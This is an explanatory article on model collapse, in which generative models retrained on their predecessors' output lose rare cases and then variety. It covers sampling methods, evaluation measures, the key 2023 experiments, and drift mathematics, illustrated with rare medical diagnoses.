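# Model collapse: how generative models trained on generated data lose rare cases and variety, and what this does to classifiers and to the diagnosis of rare conditions

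## Generative models, rare cases and training on generated data

Model collapse is the degradation of successive generative models when each one trains wholly or partly on the output of earlier ones. Rare cases tend to disappear first (early collapse), and most of the remaining variety can follow (late collapse). Ilia Shumailov and colleagues coined the term in 2023. Model collapse is a practical concern because developers collect training data from the web, where generated text and images are now common.

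Generated data, which many papers call synthetic data, here means text, images or records that a model has produced. Real data comes from people or instruments with no generative model in between. Three questions about training on generated data are often confused, although answering one does not settle the others. They are whether variety shrinks to nothing, whether rare cases survive, and whether a classifier trained on the generated data can still find those cases.

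### A model as an estimate

A generative model is an estimate of a probability distribution. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. A dataset of N items comes from an unknown distribution, $p_{data}$. Training adjusts the parameters θ of another distribution, $p_θ$, until it is close to $p_{data}$. The model then generates new items by drawing them from $p_θ$.

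If a condition appears in 0.1% of cases, a hospital archive of 5,000 chest X-ray reports will hold about five reports of it, though by chance it could hold two or nine. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) distinguishes three distributions: the true one, which nobody knows; the empirical one, which here is the frequencies in the archive; and the model's. If the archive holds only three reports of the condition, its empirical rate is 0.06%, and a model that matches the archive perfectly will reproduce that rate instead of the true 0.1%.

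The empirical distribution of the archive gives zero probability to any report outside it, as Aboulalaâ points out, so sampling from it can never yield a new report. A generative model can produce new reports because what it learns in one context carries over to similar contexts. The training data contain thousands of examples of a common finding but only five of the rare condition. From those five, the model must learn how the condition is described, where it usually occurs and which findings tend to accompany it.

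The tail of a distribution contains its improbable cases, including the reports of the rare condition. Although each case is improbable, together they can make up a significant share of the total probability, as LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) note of language in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*.

A model's support is the set of outcomes to which it gives non-zero probability. A case can stay in the support and still be missing from the generated data. Suppose a model gives a rare condition a probability of 0.01% instead of 0.1%. The condition is still in the support, but a set of 5,000 generated reports will contain half a case on average, and about 60% of such sets will contain none.

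Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. It can only be calculated from numbers, such as the length of a report in words, so researchers use substitutes for text itself. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) counts the edits that turn one output into another and averages over all pairs. Variance can change very little when rare cases disappear. If ordinary reports average 60 words with a variance of 225, and reports of the rare condition average 120 words with the same variance around their own mean, deleting every report of the condition lowers the variance of the whole archive by less than 2%.

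### Building the next training set

A round is one cycle of training a model and generating data from it. The round 0 model trains on real data. Numbering varies between papers, and Briesch and colleagues call this first model generation 1. What happens in the next round depends on how the researcher assembles its training set.

Under replacement, each model trains only on data from the previous round. Under accumulation, each round adds its generated data to everything collected so far, including the original real data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, and their names for them are still used. Under a fixed mix, the training set keeps the same size and the same share of fresh real data in every round. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*,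 define it as a set of N items, of which m are new draws from the real distribution and the other N − m come from the previous round's model.

For the X-ray archive, with one fifth real data in the fixed mix, the training sets look like this:

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Real reports of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 5,000 generated | 5,000 generated | none |
| Accumulation | 5,000 real, 5,000 generated | 5,000 real, 45,000 generated | the original five |
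| Fixed mix | 1,000 fresh real, 4,000 generated | 1,000 fresh real, 4,000 generated | about one, new each round |

Accumulation keeps all five real reports, but by round 9 real data makes up only a tenth of the set. The fixed mix has fewer real cases in each round, but its real data is new each time, so over ten rounds it adds about ten real cases that no earlier model trained on.

It matters a great deal whether the real data is fresh. Some researchers mix the latest generated data with the same real data every time. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, treat this as a separate scheme and observe that generated data derived entirely from one fixed batch of real data cannot hold more information than that batch did. They also note that an institution may be unable to reuse its old data because privacy laws, such as California's, can limit how long it may keep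 personal records.

Briesch and colleagues describe a hybrid scheme in which each round adds a mix of generated and fresh real data to the training set. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) analyses a similar scheme in which the model is fitted without information about which items are real. A result about one scheme may not hold for another, so any claim about whether real data prevents collapse has to specify the scheme.

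### Choosing what to draw

A language model produces a report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks one. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. Plain sampling uses these lengths unchanged. Truncated sampling, in the broad sense that covers all the methods below, changes the pieces so that unlikely outputs come up less often or never.

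Suppose the model has reached the conclusion of a report and gives 70% to a normal finding, 29.9% to pneumonia and 0.1% to the rare condition. (A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a diagnosis may take several of them, so this is a simplification.)

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which reduces the rare condition from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 580,000. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which raises the condition to about 2.2%, along with every error of similar probability. At any temperature above zero, the condition still has a nonzero probability.

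Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, deletes the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With k = 2, the rare condition's probability becomes zero. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling under the name nucleus sampling. This method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens at positions where the probability is spread more widely. The normal finding and pneumonia together make up 99.9%, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 also removes the rare condition. According to Aboulalaâ, top-p is the default in deployed chat systems, usually together with a temperature setting.

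Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by a token and keeps the best of the results. It repeats this until the texts are complete, then returns the most probable one it has found. It draws nothing at random, and in the example it returns the normal finding every time. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, judge it well suited to translation and summarization, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, and poorly suited to open-ended writing.

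There are good reasons to cut the tail. Holtzman and colleagues call it unreliable because it contains tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but that the model makes too likely in total. In Aboulalaâ's example, implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each position, so a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to include at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. But these rules are based only on probability, so they can remove a correct but rare diagnosis along with a mistake that has the same probability.

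This trade-off is reasonable for a user who wants one readable report, but less so when the reports will be used to train the next model. The first model may still give the rare condition its full probability of 0.1%, but a second model trained only on truncated output has no examples of it to learn from. Xie and Hu therefore list low temperature and small values of k or p among the factors that shrink the tail of the distribution with each round of training.

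### Model collapse and mode collapse

Model collapse is easily confused with mode collapse, because the names differ by one letter and the phenomena overlap. A mode is a peak of a distribution, a cluster of similar and fairly common outcomes. In mode collapse, a single model produces too few kinds of output, even without repeated training on generated data.

Researchers first described mode collapse in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines mode collapse as the generator turning several different inputs into the same output. According to the tutorial, complete mode collapse is rare, but partial collapse, such as many pictures of one dog from different angles, is common. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) adds that the generator can miss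 modes even when the training data has examples of them throughout. This is the clearest difference between mode collapse and model collapse.

If the round 0 model never produces the rare condition even though its training set included five real reports of it, the fault is in that model, and better training on the same archive might fix it. If the round 4 model never produces the condition because the round 3 reports contained no cases of it, better training on those reports will not help. The first problem can cause the second, because anything the round 0 model fails to produce is missing from the reports it generates for the next round.

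Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse, counting vanishing modes, vanishing tails and shrinking variance separately. Other definitions concern error on real data. Some researchers call any rise in that error a collapse, while others reserve the word for an error that grows without limit. An error that rises for a few rounds and then levels off is therefore a collapse by the first definition but not by the second.

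### Measures, and what an average can miss

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. If $P(w_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the i-th of N tokens, given the tokens before it, perplexity is $2^H$, where $H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log_2 P(w_i)$. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) interprets a perplexity of k as the uncertainty in guessing the roll of a fair k-sided die. The best possible value is 1. Low perplexity on real reports is a good sign, but when an earlier model has very low perplexity on newly generated reports, that may only mean the reports have become bland.

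Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide worse performance on rare cases. For example, a model might have a perplexity of 8 on each of 5,000 real test reports of equal length, five of them on the rare condition. If its perplexity on those five rises tenfold, to 80, the overall figure rises only from 8.00 to 8.02. If its perplexity on the common reports also falls slightly, from 8 to 7.9, the overall figure falls to 7.92, and anyone who watches only that figure will conclude that the model got better.

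Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, the expected error over all real data, from tail risk, the expected error on improbable data alone. In the archive, common cases make up 99.9% of the weight in population risk, so it can hold steady or fall while tail risk rises.

For images, and so for the X-rays themselves, the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a list of numbers. One then takes the mean μ and covariance Σ (the spread, and how the numbers vary together) of those lists for the real images and for the generated ones, and computes

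$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower score is better, and a score of zero indicates that the means and covariances agree. The score again compares whole collections. Removing five unusual images from a collection of 5,000 shifts the mean by a thousandth of the distance between the unusual images and the rest, and the formula squares that shift.

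The remaining measures apply to a downstream classifier, a model that assigns labels such as diagnoses and is trained wholly or partly on generated data. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. If five of 5,000 reports are true cases, a classifier that labels every report negative is right 99.9% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity is therefore more useful than accuracy for rare cases, but it is imprecise when the test set contains few of them. With five cases, one more hit or miss changes it by 20 percentage points.

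AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier scores a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be high even when sensitivity is low. If all five true cases score 0.3 and every other report scores below 0.2, the AUROC is 1, yet a clinic that flags scores above 0.5 will find none of the five. Papers also often average AUROC over many conditions. With 14 conditions, a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 on one of them lowers the average by only about 0.02.

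Counting the rare cases in generated data is better than relying on an overall average, but the count can still mislead. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a rare region, meaning everything that would pass for the rare category, from its core, meaning the most characteristic examples. A generated archive could hold five correctly labelled reports that are all borderline, and a classifier trained on them might miss a textbook case.

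## 2023: the first experiments on repeated training

In May 2023, *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) reported that three kinds of model deteriorated when each new model was trained on its predecessor's output. On 4 July, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reported much the same for image generators. Alemohammad and colleagues cite an earlier study, published by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues in March 2023, which offered only qualitative evidence from a small dataset.

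Shumailov and colleagues originally called the effect "model dementia". They changed the name after readers said it trivialized a medical condition and could cause offense. They based the new name, "model collapse", on mode collapse in GANs, which they thought the end state resembled. The preprint attributed irreversible defects to the use of generated data in training. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) narrowed this to "indiscriminate" use when they revised the paper for *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

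### Early collapse, late collapse and three kinds of error

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which one model's output pollutes the next model's training set, so that later models represent the real data inaccurately. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance. Neither definition includes a threshold, so two researchers with the same measurements can disagree about whether a model has collapsed.

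The preprint lists two sources of error. The *Nature* paper lists three, because the authors split the second in two.

Statistical approximation error arises because a finite sample can miss rare cases by chance. The preprint describes it as the main cause of model collapse. Larger samples reduce the error but never remove it. In the preprint, ten million draws from a bell curve centered on zero still gave an estimated center of about 0.00025.

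Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, however much of it there is. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters gives a high probability to the empty space between them. On its own, this error happens only once, because the data for round 1 come from a single bell curve, which another single bell curve can match.

Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure. The training algorithm may be biased toward some solutions, or the training objective may be poorly chosen. This error would remain even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent anything.

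The errors can offset or worsen one another. A more flexible model may fit the true distribution more closely, but it may also fit random quirks of one sample, and the next model will then learn those quirks as if they were part of the true distribution.

### Bell curves and handwritten digits

The simplest experiments used artificial data. Shumailov and colleagues drew a sample from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, fitted a new curve to the sample, drew a new sample from that curve, and repeated the process for a thousand rounds or more. With fewer than about 100,000 draws per round, both the mean and the standard deviation drifted well away from their true values. In the worst case, the error in the standard deviation approached the true value of 1.

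They also tried fitting each curve to the pooled data from all rounds so far, which is close to accumulation. The estimates became steadier as the pool grew, and the error in the standard deviation stayed below 0.2. They still described the changes as inevitable, though weaker. They plotted only one run for each sample size, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between the two schemes anticipates the later dispute over accumulation.

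A Gaussian mixture model describes data as several overlapping bell curves. The researchers fitted one to two artificial clusters, then fitted each new model only to 1,000 points drawn from the previous one. The round 0 model matched the clusters well. By round 50 the fitted shape was wrong, and by round 2,000 it had very little variance. This type of model suits such data and the researchers used plain sampling, so neither a weak model nor truncated sampling explains the result. However, the result depends on small samples and a very long chain of models. No developer trains 2,000 successive models on 1,000 examples each, so the experiment shows that late collapse can happen but gives little idea of how soon it would happen in practice.

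A variational autoencoder is an image model with two halves. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. The researchers trained one on handwritten digits. They then gave its decoder random lists, trained a second autoencoder on the resulting images, and repeated the process without any real digits. By round 20, the images looked like blends of all the digits. The original encoder placed each round's images closer to the center of its range than those from the round before, so the tails had disappeared as well. Variational autoencoders tend to blur images even when trained on real data, which may explain some of the blending.

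### The language experiment

For text, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it by continuing its training on wikitext2, a smaller dataset of Wikipedia articles, which they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The fine-tuned model then read each block and generated the next 64 tokens by beam search, keeping five candidate texts at a time. This produced a dataset as large as the original, which served as training data for round 1. A perfect model would have reproduced wikitext2 exactly. The researchers continued to round 9 and ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

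Fine-tuning OPT-125m on real Wikipedia articles lowered its mean perplexity on the Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then reversed part of this gain, and how much depended on whether the training data still included any real text.

In the first setting, each model trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and later rounds used none of the original text. Shumailov and colleagues give the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This must be the size of the increase rather than its start and end, because the round 0 model was already at 34 and the plotted perplexities lie roughly between 35 and 60. In the second setting, each model trained for ten epochs and every round included a random 10% of the original text. The plotted perplexities lie roughly between 32 and 42, which Shumailov and colleagues call minor degradation. The comparison suggests that a little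 real data helps a lot, but the change in the number of epochs may explain part of the difference. Each round also drew its 10% from the same articles, so the real text was not fresh.

A higher perplexity shows only that later models predicted real articles less well. To examine what these models wrote, the authors scored every generated block with the round 0 model. With each round, more blocks had low perplexity, meaning that the round 0 model would have been likely to write them. A long tail of blocks with very high perplexity also appeared, which the round 0 model would hardly ever have written. The authors interpret these as accumulated errors. The later models had therefore lost improbable text from the original distribution while producing new improbable text, so a measure of spread that counts mistakes as variety would understate the loss.

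In one example, the prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The round 0 model continued with text about Revival architecture, though it dated one church to both the 18th century and the late 19th. The round 1 model put a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The round 9 model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

Language models often repeat themselves, so the authors tested whether repetition was to blame by adding a penalty for it. Perplexity doubled, and the models were at least as prone to collapse as before, so repetition is an unlikely cause. Beam search is harder to rule out. The authors' main explanation is that random samples miss rare cases by chance, but beam search does not sample randomly. It selects likely text in every round, and would do so even with an unlimited dataset. Beam search therefore probably causes at least some of the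 crowding toward likely text, and the experiment cannot show how much would remain under plain sampling.

The small model may also have contributed, especially to the tail of errors, since a weak model makes more mistakes for the next one to learn. Other choices probably made the loss smaller. The prompts were real Wikipedia text in every round, and the authors used real validation text to choose the base model for later rounds. They note that collapse could be worse in practice because of this use of validation text.

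Fine-tuning limits the damage too, because every model starts from one already trained on a large body of text. In the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues reported only "early signs" of collapse in fine-tuned models, a qualification that does not appear in the *Nature* paper. They did not train language models from scratch, citing the carbon emissions. The *Nature* paper adds a proof that variance shrinks to zero when bell curves are fitted in a chain, each to samples from the one before, but the language experiment covered only the first few rounds of such a process and did not reach late collapse.

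### Three loops for image generators

Alemohammad and colleagues, most of them at Rice University, trained all their models from scratch. They called a chain of models that learn from one another's output an autophagous (self-consuming) loop, and named the resulting damage Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), after mad cow disease. Formally, a chain goes MAD if the expected distance between the model's distribution and that of the real data grows from round to round.

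The version published at the ICLR conference in 2024 compares three loops:

- In the fully synthetic loop, every model after round 0 trains only on generated data. The main experiments use data from the previous round alone, which is replacement.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, the original real data stays in every training set and generated data joins it. The experiment on faces kept the output of all earlier rounds, which makes it a case of accumulation.
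- In the fresh data loop, every training set combines newly drawn real data with output from the previous round, as in a fixed mix.

The authors used two main image models. They trained StyleGAN2, a GAN, on 70,000 photographs of faces from the FFHQ dataset, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. They also trained a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset.

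Image generators usually have a setting that trades variety for quality, much as temperature does in a language model. The paper puts these settings on one scale, the sampling bias λ. A value of 1 means plain sampling, and a value of 0 would produce only the most typical images, with no variation. For a bell curve, λ multiplies the variance, so λ = 0.5 halves it. Values below 1 are therefore a form of truncated sampling.

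Alemohammad and colleagues criticized Shumailov and colleagues for leaving out sampling bias. The criticism is fair for the experiments with bell curves and autoencoders, but not for the language experiment, where beam search strongly favored likely text.

They measured quality with precision and variety with recall. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to some real image, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to some generated one. (This recall is different from the recall, or sensitivity, of a classifier.) They also computed FID.

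In the fully synthetic loop with plain sampling, FID rose while precision and recall fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger with each round and was obvious by round 4. The ten clusters of digits drifted away from the real ones and merged, and by round 9 the digits were illegible.

With biased sampling (λ = 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits), precision rose, but recall fell faster than under plain sampling and FID still increased. In a further run with λ = 0.8, the digits remained legible, but the model produced little more than one version of each, and recall was zero. Checking those images one at a time would not have revealed the loss of variety.

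A chain of bell curves, each fitted to samples from the one before, helps to explain the trade-off. Under plain sampling, the mean wanders at random, in steps that get smaller as the variance shrinks. Biased sampling shrinks the variance faster, so the mean stops moving while it is still near the real data, and the output stays realistic but varies very little.

### Keeping real data, old or fresh

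Keeping the original real data slowed the damage but did not stop it. Over six successive models trained on faces, with all 70,000 photographs in every training set, FID still rose and precision and recall still fell. The damage was much smaller for digits. Over ten successive models trained with the original digits, recall stayed at roughly 0.9 even with the strongest bias, whereas it fell close to zero in the fully synthetic loop with the same bias.

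The authors conclude that fixed real data can only delay the degradation. Their chains of six or ten models are too short to establish this, because an error that is still rising at the tenth model may level off later. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, acknowledges that later work had shown the degradation can stay bounded when the real data remains in the training set.

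Fresh real data gave better results. In one test, each diffusion model was trained on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 generated ones. FID settled at the same level whether the round 0 model was trained on 2,000 real digits or 3,000. In chains of bell curves, the influence of the round 0 model also faded and the error stopped growing.

The authors then studied when generated data helps, using bell curves in 100 dimensions. They calculated an effective sample size, the number of real examples that a model trained on real data alone would need to reach the same long-run accuracy. If this exceeds the number of fresh real examples per round, the generated data has helped, because it carries information from real data that earlier models saw. With λ below 1, a moderate amount of generated data helped and a larger amount did harm. The stronger the bias, the less generated data could be added without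 harm. With more fresh real examples, the harm also began at a lower ratio of generated to real data. With plain sampling, generated data always appeared to help, though the authors leave open whether this holds beyond bell curves.

Neither FID nor the effective sample size shows whether rare images survive. Two smaller experiments test this more directly, although both used the fully synthetic loop. One used a chain of normalizing flows, models that can calculate the exact probability of any output, trained on 10,000 points from a curved two-dimensional distribution. After 16 rounds, the tails had disappeared with or without biased sampling, and biased sampling made the loss of the tails worse.

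The other experiment used a mixture of 25 clusters and plain sampling. The clusters vanished one after another over 2,000 rounds, but the overall variance did not track this well, because it can stay large after many clusters have vanished if the remaining ones are far apart. Recall tracked the disappearance more smoothly, so the authors preferred it as a measure of diversity.

### Narrower wording

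In November 2023, Guo, Shang and colleagues repeated the design of the Wikipedia experiment in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, using OPT-350M instead of OPT-125m, a smaller model from the same family. They chose the larger model to get better text and avoid excessive noise, which supports the suspicion that the small model caused some of the errors in the earlier experiment.

They fine-tuned the model under replacement for three tasks: summarizing news articles, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories from short prompts. Each chain had six models, numbered rounds 0 to 5, and every round started from the original OPT-350M. They used top-p sampling with a low temperature, with the strictest settings for news and the loosest for stories.

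One of their measures of vocabulary diversity was the percentage of three-word sequences that were unique. For diversity of sentence structure, they computed the average distance between grammatical diagrams of the sentences, and for diversity of meaning, the average distance between numerical representations of the sentences' content. Each cell below gives the figure for human text, then round 0, then round 5.

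| | Top-p, temperature | Unique three-word sequences | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.1, 0.3 | 81.1, 68.5, 49.2 | 3.17, 1.65, 0.82 | 46.6, 47.2, 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.5, 0.5 | 75.0, 48.3, 29.5 | 4.52, 3.80, 4.10 | 40.4, 39.4, 37.1 |
| Stories | 0.9, 0.7 | 70.6, 44.2, 38.6 | 4.84, 4.23, 1.96 | 43.7, 41.4, 42.5 |

Wording became more uniform in all three tasks, and sentence structure did too in news and stories. Meaning changed little. In the stories, rare words became scarcer with every round. Common features can also take over, as happened in the abstracts. Real abstracts in this field often end with a link to code or data, and after a few rounds the models were adding one invented link after another.

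Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity falls faster in more creative tasks. Their figures support this for sentence structure but not for wording. Stories lost 26 percentage points of unique three-word sequences between the human text and round 0, before any model had trained on generated data, and fewer than 6 points in the next five rounds. News summaries and abstracts each lost about 19 points in those five rounds. Stories also had the loosest sampling, so truncated sampling may explain some of the difference, though the tasks differ in other ways. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that decoding affects diversity but do not consider it the deciding factor, and they did not run a chain with plain sampling to test this.

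Guo and colleagues used perplexity to check how well each model fitted its training data. Perplexity rose in the Wikipedia experiment, but for their stories it fell from 14.1 in round 0 to 2.7 in round 5, because generated text is easier to predict than human text.

They also tried two changes to the story task. The first was to discard the 20% of generated texts with the lowest scores for grammatical acceptability. This made the decline in diversity considerably worse, probably because such filters favor ordinary sentences over inventive ones. For the second, they set aside 60% of the real stories, divided them into six equal parts and added one part to the training data in each round, so that about a fifth of every training set was new human writing. This slowed the decline only slightly. The other four fifths still came from truncated sampling, so the result doesn't show how much diversity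 the same share of real data would have preserved without truncation.

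## 2023 to 2024: why repeated sampling removes rare cases and variance

The language experiment by Shumailov and colleagues combined the effects of beam search, a small model and chance. A mathematical model can isolate the effect of chance. In this model, each learner reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly and generates new data by plain sampling, and these data replace the previous training set in every round. The only remaining error comes from the finite size of each dataset, which is enough to remove rare cases and, much more slowly, nearly all variety.

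### A rare condition in repeated samples

Let the round 0 model give the rare condition a probability q, and let it generate M reports. Each report has a chance of 1 − q of being about something else, so the chance that the condition is absent from the whole set is

$$(1-q)^M.$$

Suppose a learner generates M reports, each of which mentions a rare condition with probability q. If no report mentions the condition, the next learner gives it a probability of zero, and it can never return. If K of the M reports mention it, the next learner gives it a probability of K/M, which may be higher or lower than q.

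On average, K/M equals q, so the expected share of the condition stays at q in every round. But the chain cannot leave a count of zero or M. From any other count, it has some chance of reaching one of these in the next round, so it eventually gets stuck. If r is the probability that it gets stuck at M, where every report is about the rare condition, then the expected share at the end is r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r. Since the expected share never changes, r must equal q, so the condition eventually disappears with probability 1 − q.

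The same argument applies to every other outcome. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that the chain must end with a single outcome, and that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. With q = 0.001, the rare condition has a 99.9% chance of disappearing. A normal finding that makes up 70% of reports has a 30% chance of disappearing, though this would usually take thousands of rounds with datasets of 5,000.

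For the rare condition, how soon the loss comes matters more. The archive from the earlier example has five real reports of the condition among 5,000, so q = 0.001 and M = 5,000. The chance that the first generated set has none is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%.

For later sets, a good approximation treats each report of the condition as the start of a line of descent. Each report has a random number of successors in the next set, one on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of rare, independent events). The approximation works because the condition is so rare that its reports hardly compete with one another for places in the dataset. Let $x_k$ be the probability that the line of one original report has ended by the k-th generated set. The line ends in time if the lines of all its successors end within the remaining k − 1 sets, which gives

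$$x_k = e^{x_{k-1}-1}, \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

With five original reports, all five lines must end, so the probability of loss is $x_k^5$. This is about 21% by the fifth generated set and about 45% by the eleventh. The table gives the probability for different starting counts.

| Real reports of the condition, out of 5,000 | Gone from set 1 | Gone by set 5 | Gone by set 11 | Gone by set 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
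| 1 | 37% | 73% | 85% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 45% | 83% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 4% | 46% |

The expected number of reports is still five in every set, so averaging the count over many chains would show no change. But by set 11, 45% of chains have no reports, and the rest have about nine on average.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that this approximation never understates the probability of loss and is close to the true value for rare outcomes. They conclude that the time a chain takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original data. Similarly, in the table, a condition with 20 reports takes between four and five times as long to reach a 45% chance of loss as one with five. They tested the formula on simple language models that predict each word from the few before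 it, starting from wikitext2 and generating a million tokens per round. The formula predicted how many distinct words would remain, and it also fitted longer word sequences, which the proof does not cover.

Suresh and colleagues find their result fairly reassuring because a common word would last for very many rounds, but it is much less reassuring for a condition with five reports.

An archive also has many rare conditions, and the chance of losing at least one of them is far higher than the chance of losing any particular one. With 20 conditions of five reports each, at least one is absent from the first generated set with a probability of about 13%, and by the fifth set the probability is about 99%. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derived a formula for the time of the first such loss. They treat sampling as a continuous random process,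 in which the probability that an outcome with starting probability q has disappeared by round τ is

$$e^{-2Mq/\tau}.$$

For the condition with five reports, this formula gives an 82% chance of disappearing by round 50, in line with the table. Its estimates are too low in early rounds, such as 14% instead of 21% by round 5, because real sampling happens in separate steps. Benati and colleagues then multiply the survival probabilities of all the outcomes to find the chance that none has disappeared. In simulations with 100 outcomes and a million draws per round, the first loss came after 45.6 rounds on average, compared with a predicted 46.4.

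They also trained a small neural network to predict sequences that moved at random between 30 states, and retrained it repeatedly on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples per round. Over 100 chains, the first state disappeared after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of these times closely matched the formula.

### Genetic drift

Population geneticists have studied the same process since the early 20th century. In a finite population, some variants of a gene (alleles) become more common and others vanish by chance, even if none gives its carriers an advantage. This is called genetic drift, and the standard description of it is the Wright–Fisher model. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, attributes the model to the American geneticist Sewall Wright and the British polymath Ronald Fisher. In the model, the population size is fixed and generations do not overlap.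 Each new generation is a random sample of the last, drawn with replacement, so one parent may be copied several times and another not at all.

In the archive, a report corresponds to an individual, a diagnosis to an allele and a round to a generation. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that the match is exact when a model generates words independently according to their frequencies and each dataset replaces the last. Geneticists call an allele fixed when it has taken over the whole population, which corresponds to the single surviving outcome. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) made the same connection to genetics for image generators and suggested that researchers had largely overlooked it.

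Drift changes the shares of rare outcomes more, relative to their size, than those of common ones, although it doesn't systematically favor common outcomes. Riis gives the variance of an outcome's share after one round as q(1 − q)/M. The standard deviation of the count is about 2.2 for a condition with five expected reports, which is nearly half the expected count, and about 21 for a condition with 500, which is about 4%.

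Geneticists measure diversity by the probability H that two items drawn at random are of different kinds. Its decline takes only one step to derive. Draw two items at random from the new dataset, returning the first before drawing the second. With probability 1/M they are the same item and so cannot differ. Otherwise they are independent draws from the previous model, and they differ with probability $H_t$. The expected diversity is therefore

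$$E[H_t] = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^t.$$

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) reproduced this formula in simulation to within 0.5%. With M = 5,000, expected diversity falls by about 0.2% in eleven rounds and takes about 3,500 rounds to halve. Over those eleven rounds, the condition with five reports has a 45% chance of disappearing. Early collapse can therefore be well advanced when a dataset's overall diversity has barely changed.

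Riis shows that n-gram models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it, would not drift if the datasets were unlimited, because any consistent set of frequencies for sequences of n words would reproduce itself exactly from round to round. With limited text, a rare phrase can vanish even though each of its words survives. The generator then has to rely on a shorter context, which keeps its output fluent but makes it more generic. In a test with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis used a model that predicted each word from the previous two and generated 120,000 tokens in each of ten rounds. Rare word sequences vanished, and the generator increasingly relied on shorter contexts.

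### Bell curves

Continuous quantities, such as the length of a report or the brightness of an image, need a different calculation because every draw is a new number. The standard example is again the chain of bell curves (Gaussian distributions), here with M draws in every round.

The usual estimate of variance adds up the squared distances from the sample mean and divides by M − 1. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M makes the estimate unbiased, which means that it is correct on average. One round then changes the variance as follows:

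$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \sigma_t^2\cdot\frac{\chi^2_{M-1}}{M-1}.$$

Here $\chi^2_{M-1}$ is the sum of M − 1 squared draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This sum averages M − 1, so the variance is multiplied by a random factor that averages 1. The expected variance therefore stays constant, but the variance of almost every chain shrinks toward zero.

Variance can shrink over repeated rounds of sampling even if it stays the same on average in each round, because the changes multiply. Suppose each round multiplied the variance by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The factor would average 1, but one round of each would leave 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the original variance.

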